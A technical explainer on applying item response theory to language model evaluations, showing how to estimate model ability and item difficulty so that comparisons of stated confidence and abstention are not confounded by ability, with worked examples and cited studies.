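# Item response theory for separating ability from confidence and disposition in language model evaluations

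## Why ability, confidence and disposition have to be separated

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and questions on a common numerical scale. Each test-taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on how the two compare. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory for human examinees. Researchers now fit the same models to language models' answers, mostly to estimate each language model's ability.

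Ability estimates also let an evaluator control for ability when comparing models on something else. Suppose an evaluator gives twenty language models the same questions, asks each how sure it is of every answer, and allows "I don't know" as a reply. The models that report higher confidence abstain less. Confidence might explain this, but ability alone could produce the same pattern, because a model that gets more questions right has good grounds for high confidence and little reason to abstain. Question difficulty can have the same effect within a single model, since an easy question raises confidence and lowers abstention. Training may also have made some models bolder in both what they report and what they do, whatever their ability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence predicts abstention within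 single models even after controlling for question difficulty, but a comparison between models must also control for ability.

### The terms

An item is one question or task in an evaluation, such as a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis. A respondent is one model with a fixed prompt, sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), reasoning budget and set of tools. The same model with a plain prompt and with a step-by-step prompt counts as two respondents. In *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 20 models with five prompting styles to get 100 respondents, and gave them 100 medical questions. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the same scheme for planning problems, with an automatic checker marking each answer 1 or 0.

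Ability, written θ, is a respondent's estimated position on the scale that explains its successes across items. It is specific to the kind of task tested, so a θ estimated from medical questions may not carry over to planning. Difficulty, written b, is the ability at which a respondent has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, provided that guessing cannot produce a correct answer. The success probability, P, is the chance that a given respondent answers a given item correctly.

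Verbalised confidence is a model's own statement, in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to pick one of ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a number between 0 and 1. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Michael and colleagues define overconfidence as mean confidence minus mean accuracy. Across their eleven models, mean confidence was 88% and mean accuracy 79%, an overconfidence of nine percentage points. A weak model can be perfectly calibrated if the confidence it reports is as low as its accuracy.

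A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in some way, as distinct from the ability to do the task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call it a propensity, and give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but favours a certain gender or age. Models of similar accuracy can differ widely in a disposition such as abstention, which means declining to answer when an answer was possible. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice factual questions and later choose whether to commit to each answer or replace it with "I don't know". Their accuracy ranged from 54% to 65%, a difference that can hardly explain why their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%.

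Confidence can change without ability changing, too. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models told to play an expert claimed higher confidence and models told to play a novice claimed lower confidence, but their performance did not change notably. Models may also fail to act on their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers given in the prompt from 0 to 100. The models barely changed how often they abstained, although their stated confidence carried information about whether they were right.

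Ability, confidence and disposition are three separate quantities, but the usual measures of all three change with the difficulty of the questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that existing tests of propensity often mix it up with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty.

### One scale for models and questions

The simplest item response model bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the success probability as

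P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 0.50. P rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 0.88 when it is two units above, and falls to 0.27 when it is one unit below. The curve flattens towards 0 and 1 without reaching either, so no respondent is certain to succeed or fail.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so both must be in the same unit, just as a high jumper's best jump and the height of the bar are both measured in centimetres. A model with θ = 1 has an even chance of answering an item with b = 1 correctly.

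The scale is also useful for comparing models. The odds of success are P / (1 − P), and the ratio of two respondents' odds on the same item is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on the item's difficulty. *Models*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook on measuring AI systems, shows that an evaluator can therefore compare two models using any subset of the calibrated items, hard or easy, but only if the Rasch model fits.

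The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every P unchanged, so the analyst has to fix the origin by convention, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. We can therefore say that one model is one unit more able than another, but not that it is twice as able. Real questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak language models, and models can guess multiple-choice answers correctly. More complex item response models add parameters for both, but the Rasch model is enough to show what goes wrong in a raw comparison.

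### Two models with one reporting rule

Two hypothetical models, A with ability θ = 1 and B with θ = 0, answer the same three items, which have difficulties −1, 0 and 1. Both models convert their probability of success into reported confidence by the same rule: 0.88 becomes 0.90, 0.73 becomes 0.85, 0.50 becomes 0.80, and 0.27 becomes 0.75.

| Item difficulty | A: success probability | A: stated confidence | A: gap | B: success probability | B: stated confidence | B: gap |
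|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A and B use the same rule to report confidence, by construction, but the usual measure of overconfidence, mean confidence minus mean accuracy, is 0.15 for A and 0.30 for B, which makes B look twice as overconfident. Where their chances of answering correctly are equal, at 0.73 and at 0.50, they state the same confidence and have the same gap. The whole difference in their scores comes from the one remaining item for each. A's is easy for it, and the rule is nearly accurate there, while B's is hard for it, and the rule is very inaccurate.

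This happens because, under the rule, stated confidence falls by only 15 points when P falls by 61, from 0.88 to 0.27. Any respondent that reports confidence this way will look more overconfident as its questions get harder relative to its ability. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation of the "hard-easy effect", in which difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. Psychologists have known of the effect in people since the 1970s, and Michael and colleagues' own models showed it clearly. On the hardest version of one task, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%, while on easy question sets most models were underconfident.

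*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same gap for twelve real models on a standard set of tasks and on a hard one. The gap was larger on the hard set for all twelve, and for the model labelled GPT it rose from 0.108 to 0.372. The order of the models also changed. Qwen-30B-I looked less overconfident than Qwen-4B-R on the standard tasks (0.168 against 0.223) but much more overconfident on the hard ones (0.566 against 0.347). A ranking of models by this gap therefore depends partly on the choice of test questions, so neither ranking measures overconfidence alone.

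The invented example applies directly to at least one published finding. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) compares six models on programming questions in 37 languages and finds that the weaker models overestimate themselves more, as do models working in rare languages where they do badly. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that less competent people overrate their own competence. A and B would show it too, although neither has a specific deficit in recognizing its own weakness. The code models may well have different reporting rules, but the raw gap cannot show whether they do, and the paper itself leaves open the possibility that the effect is purely statistical.

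### What to hold fixed

"Controlling for ability" can mean three things, and they answer different questions.

An analyst can hold θ fixed by comparing equally able respondents, to see whether they differ in how they report or behave. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between two similar products. If both respondents answer the same items, they also have the same probability of success on each item, at least under the Rasch model. Chen and colleagues come close to this with GPT-5 (θ = 1.68) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (θ = 1.45), whose success probabilities on any one item can differ by no more than about six points. They asked each model how likely its answer was to be wrong and scored the reply against the error probability from the fitted Rasch model, using a measure on which lower is better. GPT-5 scored 1.06 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.13. Even perfect reports would not score zero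 on this measure, but the lowest possible score is never above 0.69, so the difference must come from the reports. A habit of stating error probabilities close to zero would be enough to inflate the score, but that habit is itself a difference in reporting. Equally able pairs are scarce, however, and this control cannot be applied to A and B, which are not equally able.

Holding b fixed means comparing equally hard items. For a single model, this shows whether something other than difficulty changes the behaviour, for example whether the model abstains more on medical questions than on legal questions of the same difficulty. Between models, it shows what a user will see when sending the same problem to each, but the models can still have different chances of answering correctly. On the item with b = 0, A has a 73% chance and B has a 50% chance, and B's gap is again more than twice A's.

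Comparing reporting rules, or dispositions, across models of unequal ability requires holding P, the chance of success, fixed. Under the Rasch model that means holding θ − b fixed, so a more able model has to face harder items. For example, A on the item with b = 1 can be compared with B on the item with b = 0, because both have an even chance of success. Both also state a confidence of 0.80. Suppose that in such cases B abstains half the time and A one time in ten. Neither the chance of success nor the stated confidence differs, so neither can explain the difference in abstention, which may reflect disposition. The question about the twenty models is similarly whether, among cases with equal chances of success, models that state more confidence abstain less.

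Researchers who study confidence in people have long matched accuracy before comparing confidence. Many use a "staircase", which makes the task harder after successes and easier after failures until everyone succeeds at about the same rate. In *Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, this held average accuracy at 0.72 across participants and sessions. A staircase aiming at 0.72 would settle near b = 0.06 for model A and b = −0.94 for model B. Matching accuracy is justified because many measures of confidence depend strongly on how well people do the task. Rahnev (2025) found this in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, which tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

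Michael and colleagues built a task for language models in which P can be calculated from official life tables and doesn't have to be estimated. The model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. For Claude Haiku 3, the true probability averaged 53.0% and the stated probability 79.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the averages were 54.0% and 49.8%. The best possible guesses would have averaged only 56.8%, so both models were near the ceiling, and their true probabilities must have been close on each question too. Their stated confidence still differed by 30 points, so these two models, unlike A and B, differ in how they report confidence.

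A drawback of matching on P is that the two models answer different items. If the hard items are also longer, or come from another subject, matching removes the difference in P but introduces differences in length or subject.

### Why a right answer is a poor substitute for P

Many studies adjust for a model's overall accuracy, or look only at the questions it got right, as easier alternatives to controlling for P.

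Overall accuracy depends on both the model and the items. Model A would score 0.50 on items with difficulties 0, 1 and 2, the same as model B scores on the original three. Overall accuracy is also a single number for the whole set, so adjusting for it doesn't account for variation between items. A model can score 0.50 because it has an even chance of answering each item correctly, or because the set mixes items it almost always gets right with items it almost never does, and it may well abstain differently in the two cases.

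Comparing only correct answers leaves much of the original difference between A and B in place, because one right answer is a single draw from P. Across the six cells of the invented example, differences in P account for only about 17% of the variance in right-or-wrong marks, and the rest is luck. Among correct answers, the average success probability is 0.74 for A and 0.57 for B. Average stated confidence on these answers is 0.86 for A and 0.82 for B, so A still looks more confident even though both follow identical reporting rules.

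Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found the same leftover variation in real data. They measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them, then kept only the problems that the model under study had solved. Signals of uncertainty still correlated with difficulty. The inconsistency of a model's answers across seven rewordings of a problem had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.42 on one benchmark and 0.55 on the other. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem that three quarters of the reference models had failed, but across seven rewordings it gave the right answer twice, a wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. Scoring that problem the same as one the model would solve in every wording treats very different chances of success as equal.

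*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) demonstrates the same mistake with simulated summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together because both follow the temperature. The raw correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes it (−0.02), but controlling for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt leaves a correlation of 0.33, which is statistically significant but spurious. The false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. More data makes the problem worse, because the leftover confounding is easier to detect in a large sample. In language model evaluations, ability and difficulty correspond to the temperature, and a right-or-wrong mark corresponds to the heat ratings. An analyst using a very large benchmark should therefore expect to find that confidence predicts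 abstention after controlling for correctness, even if the two are unrelated once ability and difficulty are accounted for.

Kumaran notes a related problem. Suppose that a model's stated confidence reflects only its chance of being right, and that the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence will then predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, because correctness is partly random and the decision to abstain is not. An analyst who takes that difference as proof that confidence reflects something more than the chance of success may be seeing only the randomness in correctness.

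A fitted P is still an estimate, but luck affects it less because it draws on every answer the model gave and on every other model's answer to the same item. *Models* points out that evaluators can put the same question to a language model many times with random sampling and count the successes, which they cannot do with people. A hundred independent runs give an estimate of P with a standard error of at most five percentage points. An evaluator who cannot run each question that many times has to take P from a fitted model, and any errors in that model will affect the estimate.

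## Fitting ability and difficulty to a table of model answers

To get P from a fitted model, an evaluator starts with a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. A cell holds 1 if the respondent answered the item correctly and 0 if not. The table can have gaps, because the calculation skips empty cells. Two respondents that answered different items are still on the same scale if other respondents' answers link those items.

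The answers in each row have to come from the same configuration in which the evaluator will record confidence and abstention. The evaluator must also decide how to mark abstentions, because marking them 0 makes the ability estimate θ partly reflect a model's disposition to abstain.

Public tables can supply many of the other rows. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that stores results item by item, and fits an item response model to several of the repository's datasets. In that fit, items from Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were harder than items from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and varied more in difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines two public leaderboards into a table of 6,544 model entries on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Many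 of those entries are variants of the same few models. Tables that researchers collect themselves have far fewer rows. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks, with one response per model and item. They marked a response 1 if the benchmark rewards it, which often means the model refused a harmful request.

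Before fitting, the analyst drops every item that all respondents passed or all failed. If everyone passed an item, lowering its difficulty always improves the fit slightly, so the estimate heads towards minus infinity. Such an item also gives no information about which respondents are more able. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these items and the unanswered ones, reducing the total from 5,255 to 5,067. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, worked with 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They also removed duplicate questions, questions with fewer than 30 respondents, and respondents with fewer than 30 answers. An item that all current respondents pass may still separate weaker ones, so the analyst can restore it when more respondents are added.

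### Choosing the curve

The Rasch model gives every item a curve of the same steepness. The two-parameter model lets the steepness vary:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve as before, and a is the item's discrimination. P is still 0.50 when ability equals difficulty. When ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 0.62 on an item with a = 0.5 and 0.88 on an item with a = 2. Two cases with the same θ − b can therefore have quite different values of P, so matching respondents on their chance of success means matching a(θ − b).

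Discrimination also determines how much each right answer counts towards ability in the two-parameter model, whereas the Rasch model uses only the number of right answers. Two language models with the same accuracy can therefore get different abilities under the two-parameter model, as *Position* (2025) points out. For example, if three items have difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations 0.5, 1 and 2, a respondent that misses only the hardest item gets θ = 0.50, while one that misses only the easiest gets θ = 1.91. On the MMLU questions about high school government and politics, *Joint Estimation* plotted ability against average score and found several separate bands of models, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. The bands nearly merged when the average weighted each question by its discrimination. The fitting procedure itself ties ability to this weighted average, so the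 bands would have merged whether or not the model families answer alike.

Neither model allows for guessing. A respondent that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and the three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for this:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With c = 0.25, a respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, halfway between the floor and certainty. The floor matters most for weak respondents on hard items. For a respondent two units below the difficulty of an item with a = 1, P is 0.12 without the floor and 0.34 with it. If that respondent reports 30% confidence, it looks overconfident by 18 points without the floor and underconfident by 4 points with it. A study of confidence on multiple-choice questions that leaves out the floor can therefore get the sign of the bias wrong.

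*Models* sets out a good argument for still keeping the simpler Rasch model, which is that only this model gives ability a unit that is the same on every item. Under the two-parameter model, a one-unit advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by exp(a), which differs from item to item. Respondents can still be ranked by ability, but a one-unit difference no longer has a fixed meaning. *Models* also gives the reply that an analyst who discards items until the rest are equally steep loses information about which questions separate strong models from weak ones. For controlling ability in a study of confidence, an accurate P matters more than a constant unit, which favours whichever curve predicts success rates best. With language models, however, the choice is often decided by a separate problem, whether the data can support the extra parameters.

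### Fixing the origin and the unit

The two-parameter model does not determine the unit of the scale or its zero point. If we change the unit by halving every ability and difficulty and doubling every discrimination, all values of P stay the same. The analyst has to set both the unit and the zero point by convention.

Truong and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both make the common assumption that abilities in the population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Joint Estimation* instead sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 among a named group of reference models, separately for each MMLU subject. Either way, θ = 1 means roughly one standard deviation above the average of the models in the table. A θ of 1 therefore represents a different ability in a table of small open models than in a table of frontier models, and an analyst can compare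 the two only after linking the tables through shared items or shared respondents.

Discriminations need similar caution because some authors include a constant of 1.702 in the formula to make the logistic curve resemble the cumulative normal distribution. *Joint Estimation* does this, so a discrimination of 1 in its results corresponds to 1.702 in the formula above.

### One ability by hand

Suppose that we already know the difficulties of three Rasch items to be −1, 0 and 1, and that a respondent answers them right, right and wrong. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this pattern most probable. For the Rasch model that turns out to be the θ at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, which is 2:

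σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) = 2

At θ = 0 the left side is 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.27 = 1.50, which is too low. At θ = 1 it is 0.88 + 0.73 + 0.50 = 2.11, which is too high. At θ = 0.80 it is 0.86 + 0.69 + 0.45 = 2.00, so the estimate is about 0.80. A respondent that missed the easiest item and got the other two right would receive the same estimate, because its score is also 2.

Three answers give a very imprecise estimate of a respondent's ability. Each item contributes information of a²P(1 − P), which for a Rasch item is P(1 − P). The three items here contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25, for a total of 0.58. The standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide when to stop testing a model. Here the standard error is 1 / √0.58 = 1.31, so an ability estimate of 0.80 is compatible with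 almost any respondent from weak to very strong.

Adding items reduces the standard error. With 100 items that contribute 0.2 each on average, the total information is 20 and the standard error is 1 / √20, or about 0.22. On an item where the respondent's true P is 0.50, an ability estimate that is off by one standard error moves P to 0.45 or 0.55. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.32. In the medical study by Chen and colleagues, which also used 100 questions, the ability estimates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by only 0.23, so errors of this size would leave it unclear which model was more able. The two can still be treated as a nearly matched pair, but their true abilities could be further apart than the estimates suggest.

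The average of 0.2 per item depends on how well the items' difficulty matches the respondent's ability. An item gives the most information, 0.25, when the respondent has an even chance of passing it. An item that the respondent passes 95% of the time gives less than 0.05, so it would take about 420 such items to reach the same standard error of 0.22. A benchmark that a strong model has nearly mastered therefore gives a poor estimate of that model's ability unless it contains many more questions.

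A guessing floor also reduces precision. With c = 0.25 on all three items, the same pattern of right, right and wrong gives θ of about 0.5, since either right answer might have been a lucky guess, and the standard error rises to about 1.6.

### Estimating everything at once

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the analyst has to estimate them from the same table as the respondents' abilities. The three main approaches differ in how they handle the abilities while estimating the difficulties.

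Joint estimation treats every ability and every item parameter as an unknown number and searches for the values that best fit the whole table. *Joint Estimation* holds the items fixed and finds the best abilities, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best item parameters, rescales to the chosen origin and unit, and repeats until nothing changes. The method is easy to program and assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. However, because discrimination and ability multiply each other in the formula, the search can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* explains a long-standing statistical objection to the method. Each new respondent adds another unknown ability, so the item estimates, particularly of discrimination, stay biased no matter how many respondents take the test. This bias shrinks as each ability becomes better known,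 so it is a serious problem for a classroom quiz but a smaller one for language models, which can answer thousands of items each.

Marginal estimation assumes a distribution for the abilities, usually the standard normal, and averages the probability of each respondent's answers over it, which leaves only the item parameters to estimate. The usual algorithm computes how plausible each level of ability is for each respondent under the current item parameters, updates the item parameters using those plausibilities as weights, and repeats. The analyst then scores each respondent with the item parameters held fixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate their item parameters this way. The method's weakness is the assumed distribution, because the models in a table are whichever ones the evaluator could get, and their abilities may not be normally distributed.

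In a fully Bayesian analysis, the analyst states a prior distribution for every unknown, including those for the items, and computes which combinations of values remain plausible given the table. The usual technique draws thousands of these combinations at random, which Truong and colleagues note takes a lot of computation. It may be worth the computation in studies of confidence, because each draw gives a complete set of success probabilities. The analyst can repeat the confidence analysis on every draw and see how much the conclusion depends on errors in P.

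A prior on ability can change an estimate a great deal when there are few items. In the three-item example, a standard normal prior moves the most plausible θ from 0.80 to about 0.30 and reduces the error from 1.31 to 0.78. A respondent that gets all three items right has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, because a higher θ always fits better, but with the prior its θ is 0.93. With 100 items and a total information of 20, the same prior pulls an estimate only about 5% of the way towards zero. The pull gets stronger as the information falls, so respondents that answered few items, or mostly items far from their level, will look closer to average than they are.

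The standard errors so far also treat the item parameters as exact, but these are estimates too. In simulations, *Joint Estimation* found that the error of an ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items, while the error of an item's parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. If each respondent contributes information of 0.2 about an item's difficulty, the information formula gives a standard error of 0.50 with 20 respondents and 0.16 with 192. Running the same 20 models ten times each is not equivalent to having 200 respondents, because the repeats reduce the noise in each cell but provide no information about how the item would behave for other models.

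### Few models and many items

School tests typically have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. Tables of language model answers usually have far more questions than models, which makes an unpenalised two-parameter fit unstable. If twenty models answer an item and, by chance, the twelve most able get it right and the eight least able get it wrong, the estimated discrimination grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits this split better. Similarly, if all but one model passes an item, its estimated difficulty can fall far outside the range of the models' abilities. In a table with thousands of items and a few hundred models, many such patterns will occur by chance.

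The damage is worst when an analyst selects items by their fitted values, because the highest fitted discriminations are largely due to chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their language models at random into two halves and fitting the two-parameter model to each half. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests.

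To remedy this, they put a log-normal prior on discrimination, which makes extreme steepness implausible, and a normal prior on the item's intercept (−ab, the part of a(θ − b) that doesn't depend on ability). Retention rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, and most of the item parameters hardly changed. Part of the rise occurs because the priors keep the first half's estimates from becoming so extreme, as intended. The steepest items still lost between a quarter and a third of their discrimination in the second half, so an evaluator who picks items for their high discrimination should expect them to discriminate somewhat less well among new models.

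Even a large table can leave some items without a usable difficulty. The table in *Joint Estimation* had more than 6,500 entries, and 121 of its 270 high school mathematics questions still came out with a discrimination of zero. On such an item the fitted P is the same for every respondent, so it never crosses 50% and the difficulty is undefined. When discrimination is only close to zero, the difficulty is defined but can be enormous and mean little. Such items may be faulty, or they may test something other than the ability the other questions share, but either way their difficulties are useless for matching.

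### How many parameters the data can support

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared item response models with one to four parameters per item on each of their eight benchmarks. The one-parameter model makes all items equally steep. The four-parameter model keeps the guessing floor and adds a ceiling below 1 on the probability of a correct answer, to allow for slips by very able respondents.

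Likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected equal steepness on all eight benchmarks. So did AIC, a score that rewards fit and subtracts a fixed penalty for each parameter. BIC's penalty grows with the number of respondents and was about five points per parameter here, compared with AIC's two. BIC favored the one-parameter model, in which all items are equally steep, on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the BIC result aside because their fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. But their own split-half test shows that some of that spread is estimation error. The disagreement between AIC and BIC therefore reflects the evidence fairly, since items do differ in steepness, but data from fewer than 200 models give only rough estimates of those differences.

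Models with more parameters did worse, except on HarmBench, where adding a guessing floor improved AIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient automatic judge gives some HarmBench items a minimum pass rate. Adding a ceiling never helped. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model it contains. This cannot happen when the software has found the best solution, so the optimisation had failed, as one might expect when fitting up to 5,000 parameters to about 170 rows of answers.

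This shouldn't count against a floor on multiple-choice tests, because the safety benchmarks score free-text responses, where a blind guess has no fixed chance of success. Truong and colleagues did include multiple-choice datasets, and they found that neither the two-parameter nor the three-parameter model predicted held-out answers better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few models to estimate the extra parameters. They judged predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted P than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Rasch model reached 0.83 on held-out answers. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would be the same if every P were ten points too low, and every respondent would then look ten points more overconfident than it is.

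A study of confidence needs a stricter check. Among held-out cells with a fitted P near 0.30, about 30% of the answers should be right, and the same should hold for weak and strong respondents separately. With a few dozen models, the Rasch model or a two-parameter model with strong priors is probably the most complex model the data can support. On multiple-choice items, the analyst can fix the floor c at one divided by the number of options and see whether the fitted probabilities match the held-out answers more closely.

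### Difficulty from other sources

A table of answers from many models is expensive to collect. Balkır and colleagues, who score generated text for quality, estimate that calibrating a dataset pays for itself only after about 70 later model evaluations. There are other ways to estimate how hard a question is, and each measures something slightly different.

Repeated sampling needs only one model. If a respondent answers an item correctly in 80 of 100 independent runs, the log-odds of 0.80 are 1.39, which is a direct estimate of θ − b under the Rasch model. The log-odds rank items by difficulty for that respondent. With 100 runs, their standard error is 0.20 when P is 0.50 and 0.33 when P is 0.90. Repeated sampling is the most direct source of P for a study of a single model because it requires no assumptions about other models. An item that the respondent gets right in all 100 runs, or in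 none, has no finite estimate. The difficulty estimates apply only to that respondent, so they can't show that a question is hard in general.

Truong and colleagues predict difficulty from the text of the question. They use the language model Llama-3-8B to convert each question, preceded by a short description of its dataset, into 4,096 numbers, and train a linear formula that turns these numbers into a difficulty. They train the formula as part of the item response model, so that the resulting difficulties fit the answers in the table. Predicted difficulties gave almost the same AUC as difficulties estimated separately for each question, including on questions kept out of the training. The formula can therefore give a new question a difficulty before any model has answered it. But the prediction uses features of the text that the model under study also receives, which is a drawback for work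 on confidence. If the formula assigns higher difficulties to long questions, and long questions also make the model less confident, its confidence will fall as predicted difficulty rises, even among questions on which its true chance of success is the same.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate difficulty with rubrics instead of fitting it to answers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to "5 or above" for something such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, or understanding other minds. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions. The classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. They estimate a tested model's ability on each scale from how its success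 falls as the demand rises, without using other models' results. Zhou and colleagues see this as the main gain, since difficulties and abilities from item response models depend on which systems and benchmarks are in the table.

Zhou and colleagues also rate each question from 0 to 100 on how hard it is to guess, which partly accounts for correct guesses, as the floor c does. Rubrics are useful for building matched sets because they show in what way two questions are equally demanding. They don't give P, the chance of success, so Zhou and colleagues train a separate predictor for each model to estimate it from the 18 demands, using that model's record of right and wrong answers.

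*Joint Estimation* gets more information from each multiple-choice answer by replacing the 1 or 0 in the table with the probability the model assigns to the correct option, when that probability is available. The estimating equations keep the same form. In the three-item example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40 add up to 2.00, just as two right answers and one wrong do, and give the same θ of 0.80. Models without available probabilities keep their 1s and 0s. Because a probability is less noisy than a single mark, it improves the item estimates faster. In simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong marks reduced item errors slightly more than adding another 100 respondents with marks.

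That gain depends on the two kinds of response having the same average, which they did not in the real data. For 22 models that appeared on both MMLU leaderboards, ability estimates tended to be higher from right-or-wrong marks than from probabilities. Most of the gap between average scores disappeared when *Joint Estimation* replaced the probabilities with a 1 whenever the correct option was the most probable. For example, a model that picks the correct option with a probability of 0.60 scores 1 when marked right or wrong, but 0.60 when scored by probability.

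The probability that a model assigns to its answer is itself a kind of confidence, so using it to estimate θ is a serious drawback for separating ability from confidence. Two models that choose the same answers will get different ability estimates if one assigns those answers higher probabilities. Holding θ fixed will then remove part of the difference in confidence the study is meant to measure. Right-or-wrong marks are noisier but safer for this purpose.

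### Keeping the ability estimate apart from what it explains

Whatever the source of the difficulty values, the evaluator should estimate a respondent's ability using different items from those used to study its confidence or behaviour. Otherwise the same lucky answers affect both the ability estimate and the analysis of confidence or behaviour.

Suppose that twenty respondents have the same ability and all report 80% confidence on the same 100 items. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 right answers if each item carries the average information of 0.2. The items' total information is then 20, so a respondent that gets five more right than expected gains 5 / 20 = 0.25 in estimated ability. Its accuracy also rises by five points, which lowers its measured overconfidence by the same amount. Across the twenty, the respondents with higher estimated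 ability will therefore seem less overconfident, and the analyst will see a Dunning-Kruger effect even though the respondents don't differ in ability or confidence. Estimating θ from a separate set of 100 items removes this false correlation, because luck on one set is unrelated to accuracy on the other.

Truong and colleagues use such a split to test whether scores generalise. They estimate a model's ability on 50 questions and use it to predict answers to 50 others, reaching an average AUC of 0.78. The same model's average score on the first 50 reached 0.50, no better than chance, but it is a weak baseline because it predicts the same P for every question, whether easy or hard.

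The rule also applies to item difficulties. With only 20 respondents, changing one respondent's answer moves an item's estimated difficulty by about 0.25, so evaluators should leave the model under study, and any near copies of it, out of the data they use to calibrate its test items. Balkır and colleagues ran 21 models at four temperatures each, and whenever they held out a model for testing, they removed all four versions of it from the calibration.

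Splitting the items makes the ability estimate less precise. If an evaluator has 100 items and uses half of them for ability, the standard error of θ rises from 0.22 to 0.32. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision, since every item then serves once in each role. The remaining measurement error in θ leaves some confounding in place, as the heat ratings did in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulation. The later analysis therefore has to include the standard error along with the estimate.

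## How language models differ from human test-takers

The accuracy of an item response model's estimates depends on how well its assumptions about the respondents hold. In *Item Response Theory*, a review for statisticians, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) set out the standard assumptions: respondents answer independently of each other, their abilities are a random sample from some population, and ability fully accounts for a respondent's pattern of answers. Analysts usually also assume that ability stays the same throughout the test and that everyone tries to answer correctly. Human test-takers meet these assumptions closely enough for most purposes, but language models often don't.

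### Related models

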